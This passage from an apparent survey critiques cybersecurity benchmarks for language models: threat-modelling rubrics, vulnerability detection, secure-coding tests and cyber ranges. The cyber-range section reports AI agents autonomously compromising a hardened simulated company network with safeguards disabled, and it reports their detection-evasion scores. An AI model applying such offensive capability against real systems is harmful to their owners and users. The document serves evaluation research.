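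Discoveries are hard to score because people publish successes but usually not failed searches. Vidoc Security reports that models identified 80% of 95 flaws that people had already found, but that figure is recall, which doesn't account for false alarms. Fort's account of curl allows a rough calculation of F1, which does. Mythos found one real flaw, raised four false alarms and missed six flaws, so its F1 would be 2 / (2 + 4 + 6), or 0.17. Curl's code has had years of scrutiny, the numbers come from a competitor, and nobody knows how many flaws remain. Despite the low score, Mythos found a vulnerability that all the earlier reviewers of curl had missed.

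## Tests of security judgement and design

Keeping a system secure involves finding flaws in existing code, but also working out who might attack the system, deciding which dangers are worth spending money on, and choosing a design that limits the damage. The last three belong to the top levels of Bloom's taxonomy. Siddiq and colleagues tried to test them in BASKET, their set of software-security tasks for all six levels.

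### What BASKET asks at each level

| Level | What the model does | Material | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | Answers multiple-choice questions | 266 questions from online courses and quiz websites | Exact match |
| Understand | Explains a concept, or names the flaw in a piece of code | 39 course questions, 100 code samples | 1 to 5 |
| Apply | Uses a concept, or describes how an attacker would exploit the flaw | 15 course questions, the same samples | 1 to 5 |
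| Analyse | Works through a short scenario, or repairs the code and justifies the repair | 14 course questions, the same samples | 1 to 5 |
| Evaluate | Writes a threat model of a web project | 26 projects from XBOW | Seven criteria, 100 points in total |
| Create | Completes assignments from a graduate course | 12 tasks in five projects | 10 points per project |

The code samples are the vulnerable programs in SALLM. Every sample has a flaw, so the test, like N-Day-Bench, can't measure false alarms. The wording of the question also affects the marks. GPT-5-Mini averaged 4.90 for identifying the flaw when told there was one, but 4.08 when asked whether there was one.

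People marked the written answers against rubrics. On questions that ask for the name of a flaw, a correct answer scores 3 if the CWE number is wrong or missing and 4 if it is right. A model can therefore identify the flaw correctly and still lose a fifth of the marks because of the CWE number.

The task at the fifth level is threat modelling. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), which describes an AI-assisted tool for the job, lists its usual products as a simplified picture of the system, profiles of likely attackers and a catalogue of threats. The picture is often a data-flow diagram, which shows the outside parties, the processes, the stores of data and the flows between them. Many engineers then go through the diagram with STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat. For a web shop, they might be:

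- Spoofing: a thief logs in as another customer.
- Tampering: a buyer changes the price in an order.
- Repudiation: a customer denies placing an order, and the shop has no record to prove it.
- Information disclosure: a stranger reads other people's addresses.
- Denial of service: a flood of requests takes the shop offline.
- Elevation of privilege: a customer gains an administrator's powers.

BASKET's rubric for threat models gives 30 of its 100 points for the threats themselves. Full marks require at least five distinct threats, each with a name, a description, the correct STRIDE category, the entry points, the assets at risk and a remedy. The other points are for describing the architecture (20), listing the assets (15), breaking down the application (10), rating the threats (10), writing an overview (10) and meeting the minimum requirements (5). XBOW planted flaws in each project, and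 Siddiq and colleagues used their knowledge of these flaws when marking. But the rubric doesn't require a model to find them, so a thorough, well-organised report could score very well without mentioning them.

The top level also tests more than design. Its five projects cover security metrics, weaknesses in web applications, threat modelling, static analysis, and secure coding combined with testing a running program, so one of them includes the task that represents the level below. The boundary between the middle levels is also unclear, because the paper's overview lists repairing code under "apply" but its experiment counts it as "analyse".

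### The scores

The paper shows its combined scores only in a chart. The table below approximates them by converting the published averages to a five-point scale. Four of the models ran at a low randomness setting, and GPT-5-Mini ran at the only setting it allows.

| Score out of 5 | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-4o-Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
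| Understand | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Apply | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Analyse | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Evaluate | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Create | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The two small open models fit Siddiq and colleagues' conclusion that models do well at the lower levels and much worse at the higher ones. Llama scored under 50 of 100 on threat modelling at both randomness settings. But GPT-5-Mini scored 92.8 on threat modelling, its best result at any level. Gemini did poorly on threat modelling but scored as well on the projects as on anything else. If language models in general could not handle judgement and design, the strongest of the five should have declined somewhat at the higher levels.

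### The knowledge boundary

Siddiq and colleagues also summarise each model by its "knowledge boundary", the highest level it reaches without falling below a chosen standard on the way. They first convert a model's raw score $R$ at each level to a number from 0 to 1:

$$S(m, l) = \frac{R(m, l) - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

Here $m$ is the model, $l$ the level, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ the lowest and highest possible scores. With a threshold $\tau$, the boundary is

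$$K_B(m) = \max\{\, l_k : S(m, l_j) \ge \tau \text{ for every } j \le k \,\}$$

A model has to pass every level up to its boundary, so one low score early on makes all its later successes irrelevant.

At the low randomness setting, for example, GPT-4o-Mini answered 73% of the questions from quiz websites and 89% of those from online courses. The harmonic mean is 80.2%, or 4.01 out of 5, so the model just passed the first level under the paper's strictest standard, 4.0. It also passed the next four levels but failed the sixth, where it got 39 of 50 points on the projects, or 3.9 out of 5. Its boundary is therefore "evaluate".

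At the higher randomness setting, the model's score on the website questions fell from 73% to 70%. That lowered its first-level score to 3.92, and the paper gives its boundary as "none", even though it scored above 4.0 at all five other levels, including 4.3 on the projects. A three-point drop on a quiz moved the model from the second-highest possible result to the lowest. This rule may be reasonable for certifying students, who shouldn't skip the basics, but it summarizes a model's abilities poorly.

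The thresholds also don't fit the formula. The paper equates thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 with raw scores of 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0. On a scale from 1 to 5, however, the formula turns 3.0 into (3 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.5, and the three thresholds should correspond to raw scores of 3.4, 3.8 and 4.2. The published boundaries match the lower raw scores, so the researchers seem to have divided the scores by five instead.

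The mistake affects several models. With a strict standard of 4.2, GPT-4o-Mini would fail the first level even at the low setting, so its boundary would drop from "evaluate" to "none". GPT-5-Mini reaches "create" at every threshold either way, because its lowest score at any level is about 4.3.

### Whether performance really falls at the higher levels

The weaker models' scores do drop, but the material, the marking and the length of the answers all change from level to level. A quiz answer is one letter, while a threat model is a long report, which four of the five models had to fit into 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. GPT-5-Mini had no such limit because its interface didn't allow one, so some of its lead may come from having room to finish.

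Marks for presentation also affect the score. GPT-4o-Mini lost 19 points on threat modelling, 8 of them for the overview, where it averaged 2.1 out of 10. That appears to be almost the lowest possible mark, since a 1 on the five-point rubric is worth 2 points. The model scored 28 out of 30 for identifying threats. An introduction is useful to a reader, but leaving it out isn't a failure of security reasoning.

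The project scores are very noisy. Each model wrote one answer per task at each setting, and there were only five projects. Llama scored 1 out of 10 on the fourth project at low randomness and 10 at high randomness. GPT-4o-Mini went from 3 to 8.25 on the first project. With swings this large, a difference of half a point on the five-point scale could easily be due to chance.

Human markers add some uncertainty of their own. Two of the researchers marked the same 237 answers to course questions and 365 answers about code. They then measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

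$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In this formula $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the markers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The results were 0.41 and 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. If chance agreement were 40%, for example, a kappa of 0.41 would mean that the markers gave the same mark 65% of the time. The usual form of kappa counts a disagreement between 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5, so the disagreements may have been small. A senior researcher settled them, and the markers then divided the answers among themselves.

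These figures cover only the second, third and fourth levels. Siddiq and colleagues report no agreement figure for the threat models or the projects, where opinions would probably differ most and where the supposed decline occurs. The projects also come from a course that one of the researchers teaches, and the researchers acknowledge that the projects reflect one instructor's view of the subject.

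All five models were small or have since been superseded. Two were small open models, and three were their developers' cheaper versions. BASKET is reasonable evidence that small models of that period wrote weak threat models. It can't support the same claim about language models in general, and its best result is evidence against that claim.

### Misconceptions

BASKET's most useful product may be its list of errors. Siddiq and colleagues read the answers that scored 60% or less and sorted the mistakes into 51 recurring misconceptions. Some of them would be dangerous in practice:

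- HTTPS protects against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to deliver a malicious script. HTTPS encrypts the connection, so the script simply arrives encrypted.
- An object-relational mapper, a library that writes database queries for the programmer, removes SQL injection completely. It helps a great deal, but programmers can usually still pass it a query they have joined together by hand. The library can also have a flaw of its own, as Drupal's query layer did.
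- If customers can open each other's orders by changing a number in the web address, the shop should accept only POST requests, which carry the number in the body of the message. An attacker can change it there too. The shop has to check that the order belongs to the customer.
- MD5, a function that reduces data to a short fingerprint, is a form of encryption.

The MD5 error came up at the lowest level and the HTTPS error at the fifth, but a multiple-choice question could test for either. Low marks at the upper levels aren't always evidence of weak reasoning, because a bad recommendation can come from sound reasoning based on a false belief about one tool.

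Many of the mistakes resemble those of students, who also tend to treat encryption as a solution to every problem. Others are less like human mistakes, as when models invented attacks such as "Distributed XSS". The list covers the kinds of error but not how often each model made them, so it is more useful as a source of test questions than as a measure of risk.

### Comparing threat models with an expert's

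Unlike BASKET, which needed people to read every report, *ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) automated the marking. Its dataset has 100 designs for systems on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, ranging from simple web applications to systems spread over several regions. Engineers developed the designs with the help of a language model and deployed the code in a test environment, so the designs are realistic but aren't taken from real companies. Two security engineers worked together on a reference threat model for each design. The dataset took more than 2,500 hours of expert work.

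The tested model reads the code that sets up the system, sometimes with a second piece of code that describes the architecture diagram. It then writes a threat model, and a program calculates how many of the experts' labels appear in it. These are results with the diagram code and three worked examples:

| Share of the experts' labels found (%) | Size of the list | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
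|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE categories | 6 | 98.7 | 92.9 | 88.8 |
| OWASP Top 10 categories | 10 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 71.8 |
| Affected AWS services | 146 in the dataset | 56.0 | 50.4 | 50.1 |
| ATT&CK techniques | Hundreds | 49.9 | 47.4 | 42.3 |
| CWE numbers | More than 900 | 39.1 | 32.0 | 27.9 |

All three models score lower as the list of possible labels gets longer. The metric is recall, so a model that named all six STRIDE categories for every system would score 100% without reading the code. The 98.7% score is therefore weak evidence of skill. The 39.1% score may be too low because more than one CWE entry can fit a flaw, as in CTIBench's root-cause task.

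Munshi and colleagues also compare the wording of the two threat models using ROUGE-L. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 70% to 84% when it was given three examples, probably in part because the examples showed it the expected format, and two files with the same field names share many words. But Claude 3.5 Haiku found fewer of the STRIDE labels with examples (20%) than without them (58%).

In some tests, the model only has to classify a threat it is given. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five models sorted six threats to 5G mobile networks by STRIDE category, and the highest accuracy was 72%. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, ran eight models in 52 configurations on the same kind of task. Larger models usually did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for the researchers to consider them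 reliable. These tests don't measure the harder part of threat modelling, which is thinking of threats that nobody has listed.

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) tested that part more directly. Six tools based on language models produced 56 threat models for two applications that identify people by biometric data. Another program matched these threats by meaning with those in four human baselines, which represent both novices and experts. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall and were worst at finding the threats that experts list. The choice of prompting method mattered about as much as the choice of model.

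This is better evidence of a weakness in judgement than BASKET's totals, because it separates what a novice would notice from what an expert would. But the study covers only two applications and, as with eyeballvul, a tool gets no credit for a real threat missing from the experts' lists.

### Other ways to mark a threat model

Deliberately vulnerable applications make it possible to score threat-modelling tools without relying on experts' opinions. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) tries this with two applications, AzureGoat and VulnBank. Each tool receives only the architecture and the data-flow diagrams with their descriptions, and its score is the number of known vulnerabilities that match the threats it identifies. The paper reports that ThreMoLIA, which the same researchers developed, covered more of the vulnerabilities in both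 applications than Microsoft's conventional threat-modelling tool.

The method suits design flaws better than coding mistakes. If a diagram shows that the public website connects directly to the payroll database, a good reviewer should object. The diagram doesn't show whether a programmer forgot a check in the code. A threat such as "an attacker may inject commands" would cover that mistake, but it would also apply to almost any program with a database. A tool that lists every standard threat would therefore score well on coverage and leave the engineers to work out which ones matter.

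*Auspex* (2025) instead asked experts to rate the threat models its system had written. They mostly agreed that the overall quality was good and the individual scenarios were realistic. People can judge relevance much better than a word-matching program, but a reviewer reading a plausible report may not notice what is missing. The survey also covered whether the tool improved the experience of threat modelling when combined with human expertise, but this doesn't measure whether the model could do the work alone.

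Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti, in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, consider a description useful if it identifies the design flaw, proposes a remedy, argues why the threat matters, and fits the particular system. "Use encryption" meets none of these criteria, while "The shop's backup server stores card numbers unencrypted, and the cleaning contractor has a key to that room" at least fits the particular system. A rubric based on these criteria would better reflect the purpose of a design review, but experts would have to apply it, and someone would have to check how well they agree.

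Expert time is the main obstacle. Munshi and colleagues spent only about $500 on running all their models, compared with 2,500 hours of expert work. Adam Shostack, a threat-modelling specialist, estimates on the Shostack + Friends Blog that their study took a person-year or more.

### Simulated company networks

A test can avoid grading opinions by letting the model act and checking the result. A cyber range is a simulated network where people or AI agents can practise attacks without harming anyone. The agent gets a goal, such as taking control of a group of computers, and the range records whether it succeeds. This method needs no rubric, and the agent can't get marks for a well-written report.

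Ranges are also good at testing long chains of reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and takes human professionals about 20 hours. If an agent succeeded at each step 95% of the time and could never retry, it would finish only 0.95³², or 19%, of its attempts. Agents can retry, so the test also measures whether they notice a mistake and recover. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next-best model averaged 16. Counting steps distinguishes between models that all fail to finish.

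The Last Ones is small and weakly defended, and its designers planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. AISI built Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review it. It simulates a company that does sensitive research, with separate areas for office work, administration and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agents had to take control of the research area without instructions on how to do it.

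| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the run counts and says AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds, though a true success rate as low as 78% would still produce that result one time in twenty. The range was saturated for the two Astra models on first use, because its success rate doesn't distinguish them, but they still differ in time and cost.

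The result is hard to explain by recall. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, and it is much closer to the "analyse" level than anything a quiz can measure. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network the models broke into had gone through threat modelling and a security design review, so its designers had already tried to anticipate what could go wrong.

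The models had some help. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit harmful use, and a mistake in the router's setup let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The range's computers had automated protection, but one of Windows' stronger security features was off for technical reasons. No person or AI was watching for intruders, and an attack that takes 15 hours might fail if someone noticed it early. Zorz also reports that the network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations rely on cloud services.

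Results from another evaluator show how much scores depend on the range. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on Irregular's network attack simulations of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Zero Energy, the same two models scored 100% and zero. Irregular's simulations evidently weren't hard enough to reveal this difference between the models. GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and that skill would matter more on a network that people were monitoring. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, so "hardened" must mean different things in the two evaluations.

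### Attack skill and defensive judgement

Breaking into a network and defending one draw on much of the same knowledge. A model that can find an unplanned route through Zero Energy could presumably also report it to the owner, which would be valuable. But an attacker needs only one route, while a defender has to consider all of them and doesn't have the resources to close every one. A defender's wrong guess can also do more harm than an attacker's, because it may shut down an essential system, such as payroll on payday, while the attacker only loses some time.

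Scoring by outcome also leaves out the reasons for a success. The range records that the agent took control, but not whether it could explain which weakness mattered most or what the cheapest repair would be. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' cyber capability. That rating is about how dangerous the models could be, and a company can't infer much from it about how well they would advise on its next network.

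Most tests for defenders are less ambitious. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* notes that CyberSOCEval's format allows clean comparisons but reduces complex workflows to simple questions.

A cyber range could also test defence by outcome. The model would receive the network's plans and choose up to, say, ten changes. Engineers would make the changes, and an attacking agent that had beaten the original network would try again. The score would also have to include whether the company's staff could still do their work, because otherwise a model could score well by disconnecting the network.

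## How the kinds of test compare in coverage and results

The difference between a model's scores on a quiz and on LSCBench, say 94% and 25%, means little because the two tests differ in the material the model is given, the task and how answers are marked.

| Kind of test | What the model receives | What it must produce | Who or what grades it | Typical size | Highest Bloom level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
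| Multiple choice | A question with options | One or more letters | A script | 100 to 30,000 questions | Apply |
| Threat intelligence | A flaw description, report or log | A label, number, name or short text | A script, sometimes a language model | 50 to 3,000 items per task | Analyse |
| Secure coding, short pieces | A request or an unfinished function | About 8 to 20 lines of code | Static analysis, or functional and security tests | 71 to 5,900 tasks | Apply |
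| Secure coding, whole applications and repositories | A specification, often with an existing project | From about 36 lines to a whole application | Functional and security tests, sometimes static analysis | 105 to 450 tasks | Create, in part |
| Vulnerability detection | A function or a whole codebase | A verdict or a list of flaws | A script, sometimes a language model | 26 projects to 235,000 functions | Analyse |
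| Judgement and design | A system's design or a simulated network | A threat model, a design or a successful attack | People with a rubric, comparison with experts' lists, or the outcome | One network to 100 designs | Create |

The last column gives the highest level any of the tests reaches, and most items are at lower levels. Tests of judgement and design are small mainly because a person has to read each answer or build each network. Code is easier to check in bulk. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study of 331,000 C programs written by nine models. It used formal verification, a mathematical check of what a program can do, and found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable.

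### Weaknesses, languages and amount of code

Wu and colleagues compare LSCBench with eight earlier coding benchmarks. The last column shows how many of MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses of 2025 each benchmark includes.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Languages | Average lines to write | Top 25 weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeCodePLT, first version | 1,345 | Python | 8 | 13 |
| CWEval | 119 | C, C++, Go, JavaScript, Python | 10 | 10 |
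| SALLM | 100 | Python | 13 | 11 |
| Copilot study, without hardware | 71 | C, Python | 20 | 13 |
| A.S.E | 120 | PHP, Python, Go, JavaScript, Java | 36 | 4 |
| SecureVibeBench | 105 | C, C++ | 43 | 7 |
| SUSVIBES | 186 | Python | 175 | 16 |
| BaxBench | 392 | Go, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby, Rust | – | 9 |
| LSCBench | 450 | Java, C, C++, JavaScript, Python, PHP, Go | 155, 1,782 or 4,120 | 21 |

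LSCBench was bound to do well on this measure, because Wu and colleagues chose its scenarios partly to cover the Top 25. The list also changes from year to year, so the Copilot scenarios covered 18 of the 25 weaknesses on the 2021 list but cover only 13 on the 2025 list.

A benchmark can include many weakness types without covering the common ones well. SALLM has 45 types, but only 11 are in the Top 25, while BaxBench has 13 types, 9 of which are in the Top 25.

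Even LSCBench has only 150 scenarios, fewer than the 168 possible combinations of its 24 weakness types and seven languages. Nearly all its C scenarios concern memory safety, which models handle best, while most of the server-side request forgery scenarios, which models almost never get right, are in Java. The six agents wrote working and secure code for 30% of the C tasks and 10% of the PHP tasks, but Wu and colleagues attribute much of the difference between languages to the uneven mix of weaknesses, so these results don't show that models write safer C than PHP.

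Eight of the nine benchmarks include Python and two include Java. None includes Swift or Kotlin, the main languages for new iPhone and Android apps.

### Coverage of the 21 knowledge areas

Software is only one part of security. The Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners in universities and industry, divides the field into 21 knowledge areas in five categories, according to *Bridging the Gap* (2024). Coding and detection tests belong mostly to two areas, software security and web and mobile security. Threat-intelligence tests mostly concern malware, attackers' behaviour and security operations.

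Quizzes cover many more areas, because anyone can write a question about any area. CS-Eval's 42 subcategories average about 100 questions each. But the questions rarely require analysis. Berriche and colleagues had four language models classify a sample of questions from eight benchmarks by majority vote. The models classified more than 95% of the sampled questions from MMLU's security questions, CyberMetric, SecBench and RedSage as testing knowledge rather than analysis.

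In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) classified the questions in common security benchmarks and found far too many on application security and too few on security operations. The paper's text and chart caption contradict each other on whether cloud security is overrepresented or underrepresented.

Some of CyBOK's areas have hardly any tests beyond quiz questions:

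- Hardware security has the 18 chip-design tasks in the Copilot study.
- The physical layer and telecommunications have the six threats to 5G networks that one study asked models to classify.
- Cyber-physical systems, such as factory controls and robots, have a little more. Besides the quizzes on industrial standards, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes 27 hacking challenges on robots, but it reports results for only one model, which solved six.
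- Privacy has a test in the same collection that asks models to find names, addresses and card numbers in text. Deciding which personal data a company should collect in the first place is a different skill.
- Human factors and formal methods have no dedicated test among the benchmarks described here. A model could recommend a password policy that no employee would follow and lose no points.

A single benchmark doesn't have to cover all of this. According to *A Framework for Mapping Organisational Workforce Knowledge Profile in Cyber Security* (2024), even university programmes seeking certification against CyBOK aren't expected to teach every area. But existing benchmarks offer almost no evidence about whether a model can help a hospital secure its infusion pumps.

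### Facts, concepts and procedures

CSEBenchmark, the question set in *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert*, divides knowledge more finely than other quizzes, into 345 points taken from three public study guides for security careers. Practitioners labelled each point as factual (to memorise, such as HTTP status codes), conceptual (to understand, such as how SSL encryption works) or procedural (to practise, such as using the network tool Wireshark). GPT-4-Turbo wrote the 11,050 multiple-choice questions, and people spent 772 hours checking and correcting them.

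| Knowledge | Points | Questions | GPT-4o | Median of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 121 | 660 | 94.9% | 91.1% |
| Conceptual | 136 | 2,386 | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| Procedural | 88 | 8,004 | 81.8% | 71.9% |

To get credit for a question, a model must answer it correctly 20 times, five times with the right option in each of the four positions, so lucky guesses hardly affect the score.

GPT-4o had the best overall score, 85.4%, and the researchers conclude that top models cover about 85% of what an expert needs to know. That figure depends heavily on how many questions each topic has. Twelve of the 345 topics, all in web technology or programming, account for 43% of the questions. If the three kinds of knowledge counted equally, GPT-4o would score 90.5%.

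The "procedural" questions also test less than their name suggests, because the model picks the right command or step from a list and never runs a tool. The researchers suggest that models do badly on specialised tools, such as the attack kit Metasploit, because these appear less often in training data. If so, the procedural scores are low because the facts tested are rarer, much as with Fortinet's products, and they are weak evidence of whether a model could do the work.

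### Filling a model's knowledge gaps

The same researchers tested whether missing knowledge causes failures on other benchmarks. They used two vulnerability-detection tests, VulDetectBench and SecLLMHolmes, and the root-cause task from CTIBench. The experiment had four steps:

1. They ran four models on the three tests and recorded the wrong answers.
2. For each model, they collected the knowledge points on which it had scored below 90% in CSEBenchmark, and put the questions and correct answers into a searchable database.
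3. They searched the database with each test's instructions and added the five most relevant question-and-answer pairs to the prompt.
4. They gave each model the items it had got wrong and counted how many it now got right.

| Errors corrected | VulDetectBench | SecLLMHolmes | CTIBench root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78% | 31% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 25% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 24% | 10% |
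| GPT-4o | 15% | 25% | 9% |

The paper's headline figure of 84% is the share of Llama 3.1 8B's errors that the model corrected on a rerun (314 of 373). But the researchers reran only the errors, so a model's score could rise but not fall. For example, a model that guesses at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions will get about 500 wrong. If it guesses again on those 500, it will get about half of them right by chance.

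On VulDetectBench, which has 1,000 code samples, the five short question-and-answer pairs added as help probably changed how readily Llama 3.1 8B called code vulnerable. That would fix many errors but also spoil many answers that had been right. If the model had kept all its original correct answers, its accuracy would have risen from 63% to 94%, while GPT-4o, with the same kind of help, would have reached only 66%. Five short pairs are unlikely to have put a small model that far ahead.

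The root-cause results are more believable because a model can't easily guess the right entry among more than 900. On that task, the extra knowledge corrected 8% to 15% of the errors. For GPT-4o, that would raise accuracy from 75.2% to at most 77.4%.

So missing facts probably cause some failures, but the experiment can't show how many. Some failures may have remained because the search didn't find the right fact, and some gains may have had little to do with missing facts. In one case, a question about null pointers in Go helped a model find a null-pointer flaw in C++. The model may have already known about such flaws and needed only a reminder to look for one, much as one added sentence improved most agents' results on LSCBench. Rerunning every item, with relevant text for one group and unrelated text of the same length for another, would help separate these explanations.

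### Whether rankings hold from quizzes to mapping tasks

Some security benchmarks rank models very differently when the testing procedure changes, which limits how closely their rankings can match those of other benchmarks. Berriche and colleagues ranked ten models on each of eight benchmarks, first with the benchmark's original scripts and then with a standard set of instructions and marking rules. The two rankings were almost unrelated on SecEval (a correlation of 0.03). On MMLU's security questions, the correlation was −0.47, so models that ranked high under one procedure tended to rank low under the other. On the other six benchmarks, it was between 0.42 and 0.73.

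They also report that a single factor explains 95% of the variation in the models' scores on 23 tasks, and conclude that most of the tasks measure one broad ability. That conclusion may be too strong. They say they standardised the columns of a table with a row for each task and a column for each model, so the factor could simply mean that some tasks are hard for every model. The severity tasks in CTIBench and AthenaBench also have a rank correlation of only 0.29, which would be odd if they measured the same ability.

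Cisco's Foundation-Sec models allow a clearer comparison. Cisco trained Llama 3.1 8B further on security text, then tested the resulting models alongside others. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for 17 models on ten tests. "Mapping" here means CTIBench's root-cause task, in which a model matches a CVE to a CWE. Ranks among the 17 are in brackets.

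| Score (%) | Mapping | Mapping, newer records | CyberMetric-2000 quiz | Multi-step threat questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | 75.3 (1) | 70.4 | 84.3 (16) | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.0 (2) | 68.2 | 93.7 (2) | 59.6 |
| GPT-5 | 72.8 (3) | 70.1 | 94.1 (1) | 64.3 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | 70.4 (7) | 61.6 | 84.7 (15) | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4 (8) | 60.7 | 93.0 (4) | 50.7 |
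| Qwen3 8B | 54.2 (15) | 46.4 | 90.3 (11) | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.1 (16) | 47.3 | 85.1 (14) | 33.5 |

The best model at mapping ranks second to last on the quiz. In the earlier report by Weerawardhena and colleagues, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct also ranks first of 11 models on mapping but tenth on three of the quizzes.

Across all 17 models in the newer report, the rank correlation between the mapping task and the CyberMetric quiz is 0.53. Without the five models that had special security training, it is 0.96. The quiz therefore ranks general-purpose models in nearly the same order as the mapping task does, but the two orders differ much more when models trained on work like the mapping task are included.

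In Yang and colleagues' first stage of training, more than a quarter of the examples concerned security, and some of these were questions about CVE and CWE entries. Their model scored 22 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B on mapping and one point lower on the quiz. It didn't just memorise the test's answers, since it still ties with GPT-5 on newer records. It may have learned which entry NIST tends to choose when several fit a flaw, which would help explain why it scored above the low seventies, where other models level off. It ranks only twelfth on the multi-step threat questions.

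Contamination could produce the same pattern in other models. Weerawardhena and colleagues found 83% of the mapping questions word for word in Primus-Reasoning, a public training set built using CTIBench.

Marking rules also affect scores here. DeepHat, another security model, scored 66% on mapping in Cisco's first report and 43% in the second. The second report required the answer on the last line, and DeepHat often put it elsewhere.

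### Knowledge and secure code

One study correlates security knowledge with secure coding. In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn 456 secure-coding rules into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. A typical question describes a page that shows one user another user's profile and asks whether the cause is unchecked input or a missing permission check. They then compared ten models' scores on these questions with how often the models' code was both functional and secure on CWEval and BaxBench.

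Models that scored higher on knowledge tests also tended to write more secure code. The rank correlation was 0.71 for CWEval and 0.63 for BaxBench, although with only ten models the BaxBench result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

The three models with the lowest knowledge scores produce most of the CWEval correlation. Among the seven that scored above 90% on knowledge, the correlation falls to about 0.14. Seven models is a small sample, and a narrow range of scores weakens a correlation, but most current models would fall in that range. Errors in the knowledge questions may also weaken the correlation. When a person checked 100 of the questions, 7 had a wrong reference answer, so a score of 92% may already be close to the maximum.

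Two of the models show how little the knowledge score can reveal:

| Score (%) | Knowledge | CWEval | BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90.6 | 41.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 90.5 | 58.8 | 34.9 |

GPT-5 Nano and Qwen2.5 14B know the security rules equally well, but GPT-5 Nano writes working and secure applications nine times as often. Much of that difference comes from general programming skill, since Qwen2.5 14B got only 13% of the BaxBench applications to work at all. General skill could also explain the overall correlation, because stronger models tend to know more and write better code.

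A model's score can also change greatly while its knowledge stays the same. On CWEval, the rate at which GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote code that was both functional and secure rose from 61% to 92% when it worked inside OpenAI's Codex, where it could use files and run commands.

Some failures come from applying a security rule incorrectly. In one task, the model had to put a user's text into an HTTP header, one of the lines of information that accompany a web page. If the text contains a line break, an attacker can add headers of their own. SafeCoder, a model with extra training in secure coding, checked only that the text was valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for characters. A line break is valid UTF-8, so the attack worked. SafeCoder followed the rule "validate input" but checked the wrong property. A quiz question about the rule would probably not have revealed the mistake.

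Training that improves other security skills doesn't necessarily improve secure coding. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes CyberPal 2.0, a family of models specialised in security reasoning. These models scored close to ordinary models of similar size on secure coding. The ordinary models had extra training in giving safe responses, which may hide some benefit of the specialisation.

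### Knowledge, hacking and detection

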